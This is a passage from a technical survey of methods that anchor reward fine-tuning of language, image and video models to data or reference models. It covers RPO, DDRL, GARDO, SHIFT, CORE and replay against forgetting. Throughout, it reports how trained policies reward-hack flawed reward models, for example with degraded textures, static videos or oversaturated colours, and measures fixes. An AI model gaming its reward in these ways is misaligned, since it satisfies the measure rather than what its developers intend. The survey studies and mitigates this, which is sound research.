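| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| After averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| After averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

The gains are small but appear on every measure. These measures test forgetting, not how well averaging prevents a policy from exploiting a flawed reward model.

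### A supervised loss as pessimism about the reward

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues measured the consequences by splitting their preference data in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. The scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. Many reward models can fit the comparisons about equally well and still give different scores to the unusual answers that a policy learns to produce.

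Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from this uncertainty and look for the policy that does best when an adversary chooses the reward model. The adversary tries to make the policy score badly, but is penalized for choosing a reward model that fits the human comparisons poorly. The penalty is therefore small for lowering the rewards of answers that nobody compared, and large for lowering the reward of an answer that people clearly preferred.

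In outline, the adversary chooses r to minimise, and the policy tries to maximise,

L(r) + η · ( E[r(y)] − E_base[r(y)] − β · KL(policy || ref) ).

L(r) is the reward model's loss on the comparisons, η sets the adversary's strength, and E_base is an average over a fixed set of baseline answers, such as the preferred ones. Subtracting the baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

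This looks hard to train, but it reduces to a familiar loss in three steps.

1. Under mild conditions, the order of the two choices doesn't matter. One can take each reward model in turn and find the best policy for it, which is the exponential tilt of the reference model.
2. For that policy, r(y) = β · ln( policy(y) / ref(y) ) + β · ln Z, and the expected reward minus the KL penalty equals β · ln Z. The terms in Z cancel, and the whole bracket becomes −β · E_base[ ln( policy(y) / ref(y) ) ].
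3. The reference model is fixed, so the only part of the bracket that training can change is the log-likelihood of the baseline answers under the policy.

Substituting the same expression for the reward into L(r) turns it into the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The result is

DPO loss − η · β · E_base[ ln policy(y) ].

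The second term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the baseline answers. Liu and colleagues call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO).

A small example shows what the extra term does. There are three possible answers, with true rewards of 1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c. The reference model gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The data contain one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is then

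ln( 1 + ( policy(b) / policy(a) )^β ),

which reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability and a does not. A policy that writes a half the time and c half the time is therefore a perfect solution, although c is the worst answer and the data contain no evidence in its favour. Adding the log-likelihood of a moves all the probability to a.

DPO's derivation already includes a reference penalty, but raising the penalty's coefficient doesn't solve this problem. The coefficient only scales the gradient from each pair, while the supervised term also changes the gradient's direction. The policies Shan and colleagues trained with reverse KL had the same problem.

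Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall in true reward, relative to any policy chosen for comparison, is at most about

C² · √( complexity of the reward models / N ),

where N is the number of human comparisons and C measures how poorly they cover the answers that the other policy writes. Quadrupling the comparisons halves this bound, while doubling C makes it four times as large. If the data hardly cover a policy's answers, the bound provides no useful guarantee of matching that policy.

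The proof assumes that people's choices follow a standard formula, in which the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference in their true reward. It also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. As in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*, the guarantee doesn't cover consistent errors in people's preferences.

In experiments on two series of 7-billion-parameter chat models, RPO did better than DPO on prompts like those in training and on the standard benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. It also greatly reduced DPO's tendency to make preferred answers less likely during training.

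The result does not apply when a data term is added to training against a fixed reward model. In Liu and colleagues' objective, the reward and the policy change together, so making the baseline answers more likely amounts to lowering the estimated reward of other answers. InstructGPT's reward model stays frozen, so an overrated reply keeps its high score however much human text the policy trains on.

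The argument requires the baseline answers to come from a distribution that the comparisons cover well, but people don't have to have written them. Liu and colleagues allow answers from the initial model as an alternative to the preferred answers.

### Human answers as a target for the reward

Researchers can also use human answers to adjust the reward. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. This gave them a convenient zero point, but it did not protect against reward hacking, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change which policy is best.

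In 2024, Rita and colleagues proposed using the score of human demonstrations as a target, so that the policy gains by matching the score of a human answer but gains nothing by exceeding it. Liu and colleagues list this work among practical remedies for over-optimisation.

This can make a large difference when a hack scores higher than anything people write. In the earlier three-output example, the ordinary answer has a reward of 0, the good one 0.5 and the hack 1. If the demonstrations are all good answers, the new reward is minus the squared distance between the original reward and 0.5. With a reference penalty at β = 0.05, this change raises the good answer's share from 4% to 94% and lowers the hack's from 96% to less than 0.001%. The ordinary answer makes up the rest.

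This control would miss a hack that scores exactly 0.5, since only the score has to match, not the text. The target also limits improvement once a model writes better answers than its demonstrators, because scoring above them earns no extra reward. Anthropic's model reached that point on one measure in 2022, when crowdworkers preferred its replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai, Jones and colleagues caution that this may not reflect performance on real tasks.

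## Image and video generators

Reward training soon moves an image or video generator away from the kind of pictures its reward model was trained on. The usual reference penalty slows this drift, but the penalty can level off while the pictures degrade, because the generator reaches half-finished pictures on which the reference model had little training. Measuring the penalty on a fixed set of pictures has produced results that people prefer, even when the pretrained model generated that set. This doesn't prevent all reward hacking, and some methods do well while still measuring the penalty on the generator's own pictures.

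### A penalty at every denoising step

Like BDPO, the earlier method for robot actions, reward training for image generators compares the policy with the reference model at every denoising step. A model's predicted noise determines the centre of the bell curve from which it draws the next, slightly cleaner picture, and a fixed schedule determines the width. With equal widths, the KL depends only on the squared distance between the two centres, so the penalty at step t is

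w_t · ‖ policy's predicted noise − reference model's predicted noise ‖²,

where w_t depends only on the schedule and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all the numbers that make up the picture. Training sums these penalties along the path that the policy itself took from pure noise to the finished picture.

Flow-GRPO, a common adaptation of GRPO to image generators, treats each denoising step as an action and adds the KL penalty. DanceGRPO has no KL penalty and instead starts all the pictures for a prompt from the same random noise. Many recent generators are flow models, which predict a velocity (the direction from the clean picture to the noise) instead of the noise itself. Their penalty is the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the fine-tuned and pretrained models.

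Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that this sum is only an upper bound on the KL between the finished pictures. Two models can produce the same pictures by different paths, so the sum can penalize changes that don't affect the finished pictures.

### How pictures decay under a steady penalty

Ye and colleagues saw the opposite problem while training Cosmos2.5, a video generator from NVIDIA. They set β to 0.1, ten times the value in their main comparisons. The measured KL stayed level from about the middle of the run, but the later videos had unrealistic noise textures.

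They blame the samples on which training measures the penalty. The reference model learned to remove noise from real videos, so its predictions become unreliable when the reward pushes the policy toward half-finished videos that don't resemble a noisy real one. Because the policy began as a copy of the reference model, both may make the same bad prediction. The squared difference between their predictions is then close to zero even though the video is bad.

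The upper bound helps to locate the fault. If the summed penalty is low, the policy is close to the reference model, but the reference model may itself be far from real video. Cohen and colleagues described the same gap for imitation policies. The direct evidence here is limited, because a KL that stays level isn't necessarily small, and Ye and colleagues didn't measure how wrong the reference model was on the videos that decayed.

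Findings differ on how much the penalty helps. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that runs with and without it show similar reward hacking at similar reward levels, so the penalty mainly slows training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found much the same for language models.

In results collected by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, however, the penalty for drifting from the pretrained model did more than slow training down. GenEval tests whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Training with Flow-GRPO raised an image generator's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without the penalty. On ImageReward, a model of human preferences that was not used in the training, the generator scored 0.87 before training, 1.03 after training with the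 penalty and 0.44 after training without it.

### Anchoring to a fixed set of videos

Ye and colleagues propose data-regularized diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL), which replaces the reference penalty with a data term.

1. Draw a prompt and a matching video from the anchoring dataset.
2. Have the policy generate eight videos for the prompt and score them. Each video's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by β times the group's standard deviation.
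3. At every second denoising step, compute the ordinary diffusion loss on the dataset video at the matching noise level.
4. Subtract from that loss the advantage times the log-probability of the policy's own denoising step.
5. Change the weights to lower the total.

On its own, a data term has a weakness described earlier: the best policy can put most of its probability on a hack that is missing from the data. In theory, DDRL closes this gap by transforming the reward r into

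λ(r) = −exp( −(r − Z) / β ), with Z = β · ln E_D[ exp( r/β ) ].

The effect follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a data term. With γ set to 1 and λ(r) in place of the reward, it becomes

policy(y) = p_D(y) / ( L + exp( −(r(y) − Z) / β ) ).

If L is zero, this equals p_D(y) · exp( (r(y) − Z)/β ). The definition of Z makes these probabilities add up to one, so L is zero and the best policy is the exponential tilt of the data. Every transformed reward is negative and therefore below L, so an output missing from the data gets no probability, however high its reward.

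The table applies this to the earlier example of an ordinary output, a good one and a hack.

| | A (ordinary) | B (good) | C (hack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Transformed reward, β = 0.1 | −15.7 | −0.11 | −0.0007 |
| Best policy, plain reward, γ = 0.1 | 9% | 2% | 89% |
| Best policy, transformed reward | 6% | 94% | 0% |

The transform flattens high rewards, so the hack's lead over the good output shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.1, while the ordinary output falls far behind both. But a small error in training could undo this protection, because a policy that replaced a tenth of its outputs with the hack, all taken from B's share, would lower the objective by only 0.0007.

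### What the practical version leaves out

Ye and colleagues omit the transform from the algorithm they tested, saying that this keeps the scale of the rewards comparable with that of other methods. They also drop the weights that tie the diffusion loss to likelihood. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the tested version, which combines a linear reward with a plain data term. Its objective doesn't rule out a hack that scores higher than every video in the dataset.

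Dividing by the group's standard deviation moves the method further from the theory, because the strength of the anchor relative to the reward then changes from prompt to prompt. When a group's videos all score about the same, the division magnifies tiny differences that may be errors in the reward model. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *GARDO* that leaving out the division reduced reward hacking in image generators, though not enough to solve the problem.

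If DDRL resists hacking in practice, the reason must lie in how training proceeds, not in the proven optimum. One plausible reason is that the main runs were short and ended while rewards were still rising slowly, so the policy had not settled at any optimum. Another is that the network uses the same weights for the dataset videos and its own, so a change that damages its handling of real video raises the diffusion loss, even if the dataset contains nothing like the hack.

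### What voters preferred

Ye and colleagues tested DDRL on versions of Cosmos2.5 with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, using about a million GPU hours in total. One reward, VideoAlign, averages scores for visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt. The other, VBench, averages five automatic measures such as smoothness and consistency. Each model generated videos from text alone and from text with a starting image.

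In an early test of 256 training iterations, people compared each method's videos with those of the original model. They preferred DDRL's videos in 32% of comparisons and the original model's in 16%. They preferred DanceGRPO's and Flow-GRPO's videos in at most 8% of comparisons and the original model's in 32% to 84%, although the two methods' rewards had mostly risen. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore halved the training to 128 iterations and tuned the rival methods carefully.

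Fifteen researchers then made about 9,600 blind comparisons between DDRL and its rivals, choosing the better video in each pair or declaring a tie. A rival's vote margin is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage DDRL won, so a negative margin favors DDRL. The table gives the results for text-to-video generation with the VideoAlign reward.

| Training | Reward, 2B | Vote margin, 2B | Reward, 14B | Vote margin, 14B |
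|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.359 | −8.4 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.494 | −4.9 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.476 | −6.7 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – | 0.555 | – |

With the smaller model, DanceGRPO received a higher reward than DDRL but fewer votes. Its scores for motion and visual quality rose sharply, while its score for following the prompt fell from 1.69 to 1.50. All three of DDRL's scores rose.

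DDRL won all 24 comparisons with rival methods, across model sizes, rewards and tasks, by 3.1 to 22.9 points. Each comparison had about 400 votes on average, so chance could explain the smallest margins, but it is unlikely to explain DDRL winning every time. About half of the voters had co-written the paper. They didn't know which method had made which video, but some may have recognised the oversaturated colours that DanceGRPO tends to produce.

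In seven of the eight settings, DanceGRPO lost to DDRL by a smaller margin than the untrained model did, so the votes are not evidence that the rivals' shorter runs made the videos worse than no training. The evidence that rival methods damage the videos comes mainly from the longer runs.

When a checkpoint's diffusion loss rose by more than 10%, most of its videos were hacked, so developers may be able to use the loss as a warning sign without collecting votes. DDRL can also replace supervised fine-tuning, because its data term is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning. Applied directly to a pretrained model, DDRL earned rewards comparable to those from 20,000 iterations of supervised fine-tuning followed by DDRL.

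### Anchoring to the model's own pictures

In the most informative test of anchor choice, Ye and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, to write legible text in its pictures. A program read the text and scored its accuracy. The anchoring dataset consisted of pictures the generator had made before this training, and the test used no real images.

| Training | Text accuracy | ImageReward | Vote margin against DDRL |
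|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 1.13 | – |
| DanceGRPO | 0.846 | 0.80 | −53.0 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.845 | 1.03 | −22.1 |
| DDRL | 0.823 | 1.14 | – |

Many of the anchoring pictures contained misspelled text but had detailed, realistic backgrounds. DDRL kept the detailed backgrounds while improving the spelling. The other methods tended to simplify the scene and put a large caption in the middle.

In this comparison, Flow-GRPO and DDRL both anchored the policy to the same pretrained model. Flow-GRPO measured the penalty for departing from that model on the policy's own pictures, while DDRL measured it on a fixed set of pictures generated by the pretrained model. Much of DDRL's advantage may therefore come from measuring the penalty on fixed samples rather than from using real data. Language model developers use self-generated data in a similar way.

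The test can't separate the effect of the fixed samples from that of the KL direction, because the two methods differ in both. It also didn't include a version anchored to real photographs, which might have done even better.

### Penalising only suspicious pictures

If the problem is how training measures the penalty, a developer can keep the pretrained model as the anchor and change the measurement. He et al. argue that an image needs a penalty only when its reward is misleading, so their method, GARDO, applies the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images in each batch whose rewards seem most suspect.

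To find those pictures, GARDO compares the training reward with two other reward models. For each of the three, it calculates the share of the batch that a picture outscores. The suspicion score is the share for the training reward minus the average of the other two shares. If the training reward is text accuracy, a picture that outscores 95% of the batch on it but only 30% and 40% on the other two has a suspicion score of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. GARDO never trains the policy to raise the other two rewards.

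GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever KL passes a threshold or a set number of steps has gone by. It gives a larger boost to good pictures that differ from the rest of their group. The table gives results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
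| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the variety boost | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO learned as fast as training without a penalty and lost much less quality, but its HPSv3 score still fell below the original model's. The ordinary penalty preserved quality better but slowed learning. The gain in variety is harder to interpret because it appears to be measured in the same feature space that GARDO's boost uses.

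A penalty for departing from the original model can limit how much a generator improves at a counting task. He and colleagues trained the generator to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model got this right 1% of the time. Training raised the figure to 9% with the penalty at β = 0.04, 28% without a penalty and 38% with GARDO.

GARDO sets no fixed limit on total drift because its reference model moves. When He and colleagues extended a text-rendering run from 600 to 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and variety from 21.60 to 21.03. These losses are small, but they are in the direction one would expect with a moving reference.

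### Adding fresh noise to finished pictures

Centered Reward Distillation, the method of Zhu and colleagues, measures the penalty by adding fresh noise to a picture that the policy has completed, then comparing the policy's prediction on the noisy picture with the reference model's. The reference model learned from pictures with noise added in the same way, but its prediction may still be unreliable if the finished picture is itself strange.

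The method learns from the reward through the exponential tilt, under which a picture's reward equals β · ln( policy(y) / ref(y) ) + β · ln Z, as in the derivation of RPO. Z is the same for every picture made for one prompt, so subtracting the average over those pictures from both sides removes it. Training then makes the policy's centred log-ratios match the centred rewards. The method estimates each log-ratio from the difference between the policy's and the reference's diffusion losses on the same picture. The reference model in this formula slowly follows the policy, so a separate penalty ties the policy to the original model.

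That penalty is unusual in two ways. Its anchor is the pretrained model with guidance, a standard technique that runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. Without guidance, the pretrained model makes much worse pictures, and a strong penalty would pull the policy toward them. The penalty also grows with a picture's reward, so low-scoring pictures can change freely while the best-scoring ones, where hacks are most likely, stay closer to the anchor.

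| Training | Task score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 (GenEval) | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO with penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.93 | 0.98 | 22.48 |
| None | 0.59 (text) | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO with penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

PickScore is another model of human preferences. By these measures, the new method performs about as well as Flow-GRPO with an ordinary penalty. Its main advantage is faster training.

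Flow-GRPO did better in Zhu and colleagues' tests than in the human vote comparing it with DDRL. This may be because the tests measured picture quality on DrawBench, a general set of prompts, while training for legible text mainly damages pictures that contain text. Passaro and colleagues found that in one lightly penalised run, variety halved on text prompts, from 0.258 to 0.128, but fell only from 0.274 to 0.245 on DrawBench.

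### Comparing whole groups of pictures

Passaro and colleagues keep the ordinary penalty and add a reward that depends on the group as a whole. In their main version, the extra reward for a picture is

average distance to the policy's other pictures − average distance to the pretrained model's pictures.

Suppose the pretrained model draws zebras facing left half the time, but the policy now does so 90% of the time. The distance between two zebras is 0 if they face the same way and 1 otherwise. A left-facing zebra has an average distance of 0.1 from the policy's zebras and 0.5 from the pretrained model's, so its reward is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. A right-facing one gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Training therefore brings back right-facing zebras, and both rewards reach zero when the mix is even again.

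Two other versions measure distance differently. One compares the average and spread of image features with those of the pretrained model. The other uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two pictures look to people, and rewards variety but does not keep the model close to its pretrained version. The researchers added each version to RAM, a fast training method with an ordinary penalty, and compared the results at the same GenEval score, 0.96.

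| Training | Drift from the pretrained model | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.302 |
| RAM with its ordinary penalty | 119.9 | 0.174 |
| With the main group reward | 110.8 | 0.196 |
| With the feature-based reward | 112.0 | 0.193 |
| With the DreamSim reward | 114.5 | 0.225 |

The main version raised variety by 13%, and the DreamSim reward raised it by 29%, though part of the larger gain may come from training on a closely related measure. All of the trained models remained much less varied than the original. Strengthening the ordinary penalty could not have achieved the same gains, because RAM failed to reach 0.96 reliably at any higher β the researchers tried.

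The extra rewards lengthened each training step by only 3% to 9% and needed no real images. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the policy toward the pretrained model also preserves that model's biases.

### Anchoring to real video

Real footage can supply something that a pretrained video generator lacks, such as convincing movement. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, combine it with a reward for realistic motion. The reward comes from networks that learn to tell real videos from generated ones by following how pixels and tracked points move. The training loss is

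advantage · diffusion loss on the policy's own video + diffusion loss on a real video.

When a generated video has a positive advantage, training lowers the diffusion loss on it, which makes similar videos more likely. The table gives results for Stable Video Diffusion, which turns a still image into a short video. Training time is relative to supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | Appearance | Motion | Amount of movement | Training time |
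|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.68 | 85.89 | 4.39 | – |
| Real video only | 85.07 | 76.09 | 2.69 | 1 |
| Flow-GRPO | 83.61 | 86.67 | 4.44 | 19.35 |
| SHIFT | 83.69 | 86.70 | 4.40 | 2.46 |

Supervised fine-tuning on real videos made the generated videos nearly static, even though the real ones contained movement. Ye, Yang and colleagues explain that the diffusion loss does not specifically reward preserving the strength of movement, so training favours stable videos with little motion. A data term can thus pull a policy toward traits that the data lack.

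SHIFT avoided this loss of motion but raised the overall score only slightly, from 84.41 for the original model to 84.69, and from 86.27 to 86.40 on Wan2.2, a 5-billion-parameter generator. Its clearest benefit over Flow-GRPO was that it used about an eighth as much compute.

The real-video anchor also did not stop reward hacking on its own. With only the short-term motion reward, the motion score rose to 91.01, but the appearance score fell to 81.62 and the videos became statistically less like real ones. Ye, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the random noise levels at which they computed the reward and anchor losses. High noise levels mostly govern motion, and low ones govern detail. When they drew a separate noise level for each loss, the anchor was often not applied at the levels where the reward had the strongest effect.

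Using the same noise level for both losses raised the appearance score to 82.53. Retraining the reward networks on the policy's latest videos raised it to 83.06. The complete method, which adds a reward for long-term motion, reached 83.63, almost the same as the original model's score.

### When a data term is not enough

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the video generator Wan2.1 against a fixed reward model that scores half-finished videos in the generator's compressed format. Without an anchor, the videos blurred within 15 training steps and collapsed by step 100.

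Adding a diffusion-style loss on real videos prevented the sudden collapse, but quality still declined. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while the share of videos with substantial movement fell from 68% to 28% and image quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos well above real ones.

This result doesn't directly contradict the DDRL results, because Su and colleagues send the reward model's gradient straight into the generator. That makes flaws in the reward easier to find than with GRPO, which compares finished videos. But the result confirms that a policy trained with a data term can still exploit a fixed reward. In a longer run with the anchor, the reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 steps, so the anchor also limited what the policy could learn.

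CORE keeps correcting the reward by updating the reward model about ten times before each update to the generator, using new generated videos and both good and poor real ones. The generator also stops gaining reward once its video scores as high as a real video for the same prompt, much as Rita and colleagues proposed for language models. Another term keeps the features of the generated and real videos similar.

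With these changes and the data term, the generator's total VBench score rose from 83.96 to 84.92. Retraining the reward model wasn't enough by itself, because the generator went back to making nearly static videos when it was trained to reach a fixed high score instead of matching the real video.

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) uses real videos only to compute the reward and never trains the generator to reproduce them. A vision-language model compares each generated video with a real one that has the same caption and judges the generated video's physics and visual quality. The fine-tuned generator scored 55.38 on the VBench-2.0 benchmark, 2.39 points above the original model.

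## Whether the anchoring data must be human

A developer who lacks suitable human text can have the model write the anchoring data before fine-tuning. In the most direct comparison so far, such text protected a language model's earlier abilities about as well as its original training text did. But the text contains only what the model has already learned, including its mistakes, and if each new model writes the data for the next, more information is lost each time. Human text avoids these problems, although recent web pages are an unreliable source of it because models wrote some of them.

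### Data sampled from the old model

Training on samples from the old model uses a data term, but it still anchors the policy to that model. The policy could learn something new from InstructGPT's web text, but not from self-generated text or from the generated pictures that anchored DDRL's text-rendering test.

Marek and colleagues compared the two kinds of data on a language model with 205 million parameters. They pretrained it on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model mathematics but worsened its predictions on web text. A KL penalty for changing the old model's next-token predictions reduced forgetting the most, and it worked on both the original text and text the model had written. Likelihood training in place of the KL penalty did only slightly worse. LoRA, which trains a small set of added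 weights and leaves the others fixed, learned less mathematics and forgot more.

On text sampled from the old model, the KL penalty and likelihood training have the same gradient on average. Likelihood training uses only the sampled token as the target at each position, while the KL penalty uses the old model's probabilities for every possible token. The KL penalty's gradient is therefore less noisy for the same amount of text.

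Chat models are harder to sample from, because they learn to write answers and may be unable to write the users' questions. Marek and colleagues prompted a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model with only the marker that opens a pretraining document, and it wrote what looked like pretraining text, including the start of a medical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. In the Verilog experiment, a KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting, as did the penalty on borrowed OLMo text. That was their only test on a model of this size, and most of the others used models with at most 46 million parameters.

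### When a model has no room left

Replay can't protect everything if the network has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can store about 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

In one experiment, two models pretrained on English and Spanish were fine-tuned on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without losing English. The model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter lost some English with every gain in Spanish, and changing the strength of the penalty only changed the balance between the two languages.

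This limit could affect real products, because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. When a model has spare capacity, replay also lets developers use a high learning rate. A low rate reduces forgetting too, but it needs many more training steps.

### Replay can also help the new task

Developers usually replay old data to protect old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the new task. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, with 4 million from the target task and the rest from general web text. Some runs mixed more of this web text into fine-tuning and shortened pretraining to match, so every run had the same number of steps.

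They measured the benefit of replay as how many times as much target data a developer would need to get the same improvement without it. The last column uses a stronger baseline, in which pretraining and fine-tuning share one learning-rate schedule.

| Target task | Separate schedules | Shared schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| Code | 1.09 | 1.53 |

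Replay stopped helping when three quarters of the target data had already appeared in pretraining. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay could help because it slightly reduces an instability in the first steps of fine-tuning, and because it may keep the model from overfitting a small dataset.

They also tested 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and up to 2% on questions in Basque. As in the Verilog experiment, they used substitutes for Llama's own training data. For web navigation, the substitutes were two public collections of conversations written largely by other models, so the benefit did not depend on human authorship. They did not try text from the model being trained, and none of the runs used a reward.

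### A recipe that mixes both

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a current recipe that uses both original and self-generated replay. Drayson starts with Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, and uses supervised fine-tuning to teach it Welsh, British customs and how to use a computer terminal. About 22% of the 116,000 training examples are replay. The unmodified model wrote 8,200 chats and 2,060 reasoning traces, and another 15,000 examples come from the data NVIDIA originally used to fine-tune it. This original data isn't clearly human either, because Drayson counts it among the examples that match the model's own output.

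Accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.7% on terminal tasks and from 56.0% to 61.25% on a Welsh knowledge test. Accuracy on school mathematics hardly changed, going from 93.6% to 94.0%. Drayson credits replay with preserving the old abilities, but did not report a 120-billion-parameter run without it.

Trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter version give some idea of what self-generated replay contributed.

| Training | Instruction following | Mathematics |
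|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7 | 85.8 |
| New tasks only | 86.1 | 81.7 |
| With self-generated replay | 88.2 | 81.1 |

Replay recovered most of the loss in instruction following and none of the loss in mathematics. The replay prompts asked for chat and instruction following, so few of the answers may have involved mathematics, which could explain the difference. Drayson also changed other settings between runs, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a separate series of trials, instruction following fell from 83.7 to 76.9 once the mix included Welsh chats, even with self-generated replay. These losses led Drayson to add the original data to the final recipe.

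### Whether stored data are needed at all

A competing explanation is that reward training protects old abilities without replay because the model learns from its own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any digit of the right parity as correct, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

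Forward KL from the original network, measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change explained at most 58%. In language models, KL on the new task explained 71%. If this holds generally, a developer can estimate forgetting without data from the old tasks.

Reward training keeps this KL small because it reweights answers the model already gives. If the reward only separates right answers from wrong ones, discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the probabilities of the rest gives the error-free policy with the lowest reverse KL from the current one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, reward training ends at the correct policy closest to its starting point.

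The advantage isn't specific to reinforcement learning. In the digits experiment, supervised training on the correct labels that would keep the network closest to its original predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Retaining by Doing*, that a model forgets less when it learns from its own current outputs. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on three tasks and tested them on other tasks, including mathematics and safety. In one case, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on a larger model's correct answers to general-knowledge questions gained 11.1 points on that task but lost an average of 38.5 on the others. When trained with GRPO instead, it gained 14.6 points and lost nothing. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

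The two papers disagree about how well KL predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across 18 runs. The table shows six of those runs, all on a 1-billion-parameter Llama. In the number puzzles, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A negative drop means the other tasks improved.

| Training | KL, general knowledge | Drop on other tasks | KL, number puzzles | Drop on other tasks |
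|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 | 796.7 | 25.3 |
| Larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 4.1 | 0.3 | 70.6 | −0.6 |

GRPO had the lowest KL and usually the least forgetting by a wide margin, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But KL did not reliably predict which of the two supervised methods would forget less. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model with the larger KL forgot less. KL values also aren't comparable across tasks. GRPO had a higher KL on number puzzles than either supervised method had on general knowledge, yet it forgot nothing.

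The first row of the table shows a second problem. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model's correct answers are samples from the error-free policy closest to that model. Yet training on a fixed set of these answers, drawn beforehand, caused severe forgetting and a large KL. A nearby target therefore doesn't ensure that the trained network stays nearby, perhaps because the network overfits the fixed set. Drawing new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting. A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less.

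Learning from current outputs does not always prevent forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model trained with reverse KL also began to forget when the new task was far from anything it already did. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that a policy cannot lose much reward on an old task if its KL from the old model is small on that task's text. GRPO's usual penalty covers only the new task's prompts, so getting this guarantee requires stored prompts from the old task or text generated by the old model.

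*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that the training target also matters. It considers an old and a new behaviour that compete for the same probability. If 10% of the supervised examples show the old behaviour, the best-fitting model shows it 10% of the time. Training with reverse KL can preserve the old behaviour without replaying old examples, but only because the target distribution already includes that behaviour.

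### Rehearsing stored answers during reward training

Li, Zhou and colleagues train on both current outputs and a fixed set of old ones. They also tested the method from the SQL experiment on mathematics. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks, with 8 to 64 attempts allowed at each question.

| Training | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen mathematics model, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.1 | 65.4 |
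| GRPO | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| With reverse KL | 49.6 | 68.0 |
| With forward KL on stored answers | 54.4 | 70.4 |

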